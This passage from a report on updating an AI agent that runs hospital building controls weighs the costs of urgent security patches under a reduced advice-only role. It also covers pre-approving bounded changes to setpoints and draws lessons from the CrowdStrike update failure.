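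In the model, this can be better than either rushing or waiting. Suppose a harmful update could cost $10 million and an open hole costs $5,000 a day. The best wait under the ordinary pathway is 23 days, with an expected cost of about $165,000. Now suppose the hospital installs the patched version immediately but limits it to giving advice, so that a mistake could cost at most $100,000. With p still at 5%, the expected harm is $5,000. If running the rooms without the agent's control costs $500 a day, the hospital can then take 46 days to test the version for full control, at an expected cost of about $28,000. The total is $33,000, a fifth of the cost of waiting with the hole open.

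If the security flaw is only in the agent, the hospital may do better to disconnect the agent until the patch has passed its tests. If the flaw is in the local controllers, the hospital can't shut them off, because the building needs them. It can instead cut their outside connections, patch one spare controller first, and keep an engineer beside the plant while replacing the others.

Suppliers will be tempted to call ordinary releases emergencies. The hospital's security staff should therefore decide whether a fix is urgent, and the contract should set a deadline for finishing the skipped tests. If the tests aren't finished by then, the agent should stay in its reduced role. Otherwise, a temporary exception can easily become the normal way to install updates.

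### Approving a range of changes in advance

For routine updates, an owner can approve a range of changes once and let the supplier work within it, much like the predetermined plans for medical devices. For update B, the hospital might allow a retrained policy's chilled-water setpoint to differ from the approved policy's by up to half a degree. The supplier would check the difference on a year of recorded data, and a local controller would enforce the outer temperature limits. Only a version that stayed within the range at every point could go through a short pathway instead of the full one.

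The owner should define the permitted range by what the agent does, not by the size of the edit, and measure the half-degree limit from a fixed policy. If the supplier measured it from last month's version, twelve permitted changes in the same direction could move the setpoint by six degrees in a year.

CrowdStrike's failure shows how such an arrangement can go wrong. The company stress-tested each new type of rule with a sample rule, then released later rules of that type with fewer checks. The rule that caused the crash fit the permitted format but used an input that no earlier test had properly exercised. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule, even if its type has already passed.

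A building owner should pre-approve only the range of settings that tests have covered. If the software accepts chilled-water setpoints from 5 to 15 degrees but engineers have tested the plant only between 6 and 9, the pre-approved range is 6 to 9. The approval should lapse whenever the plant changes, because a setpoint that was safe with two working chillers may not be safe with one.
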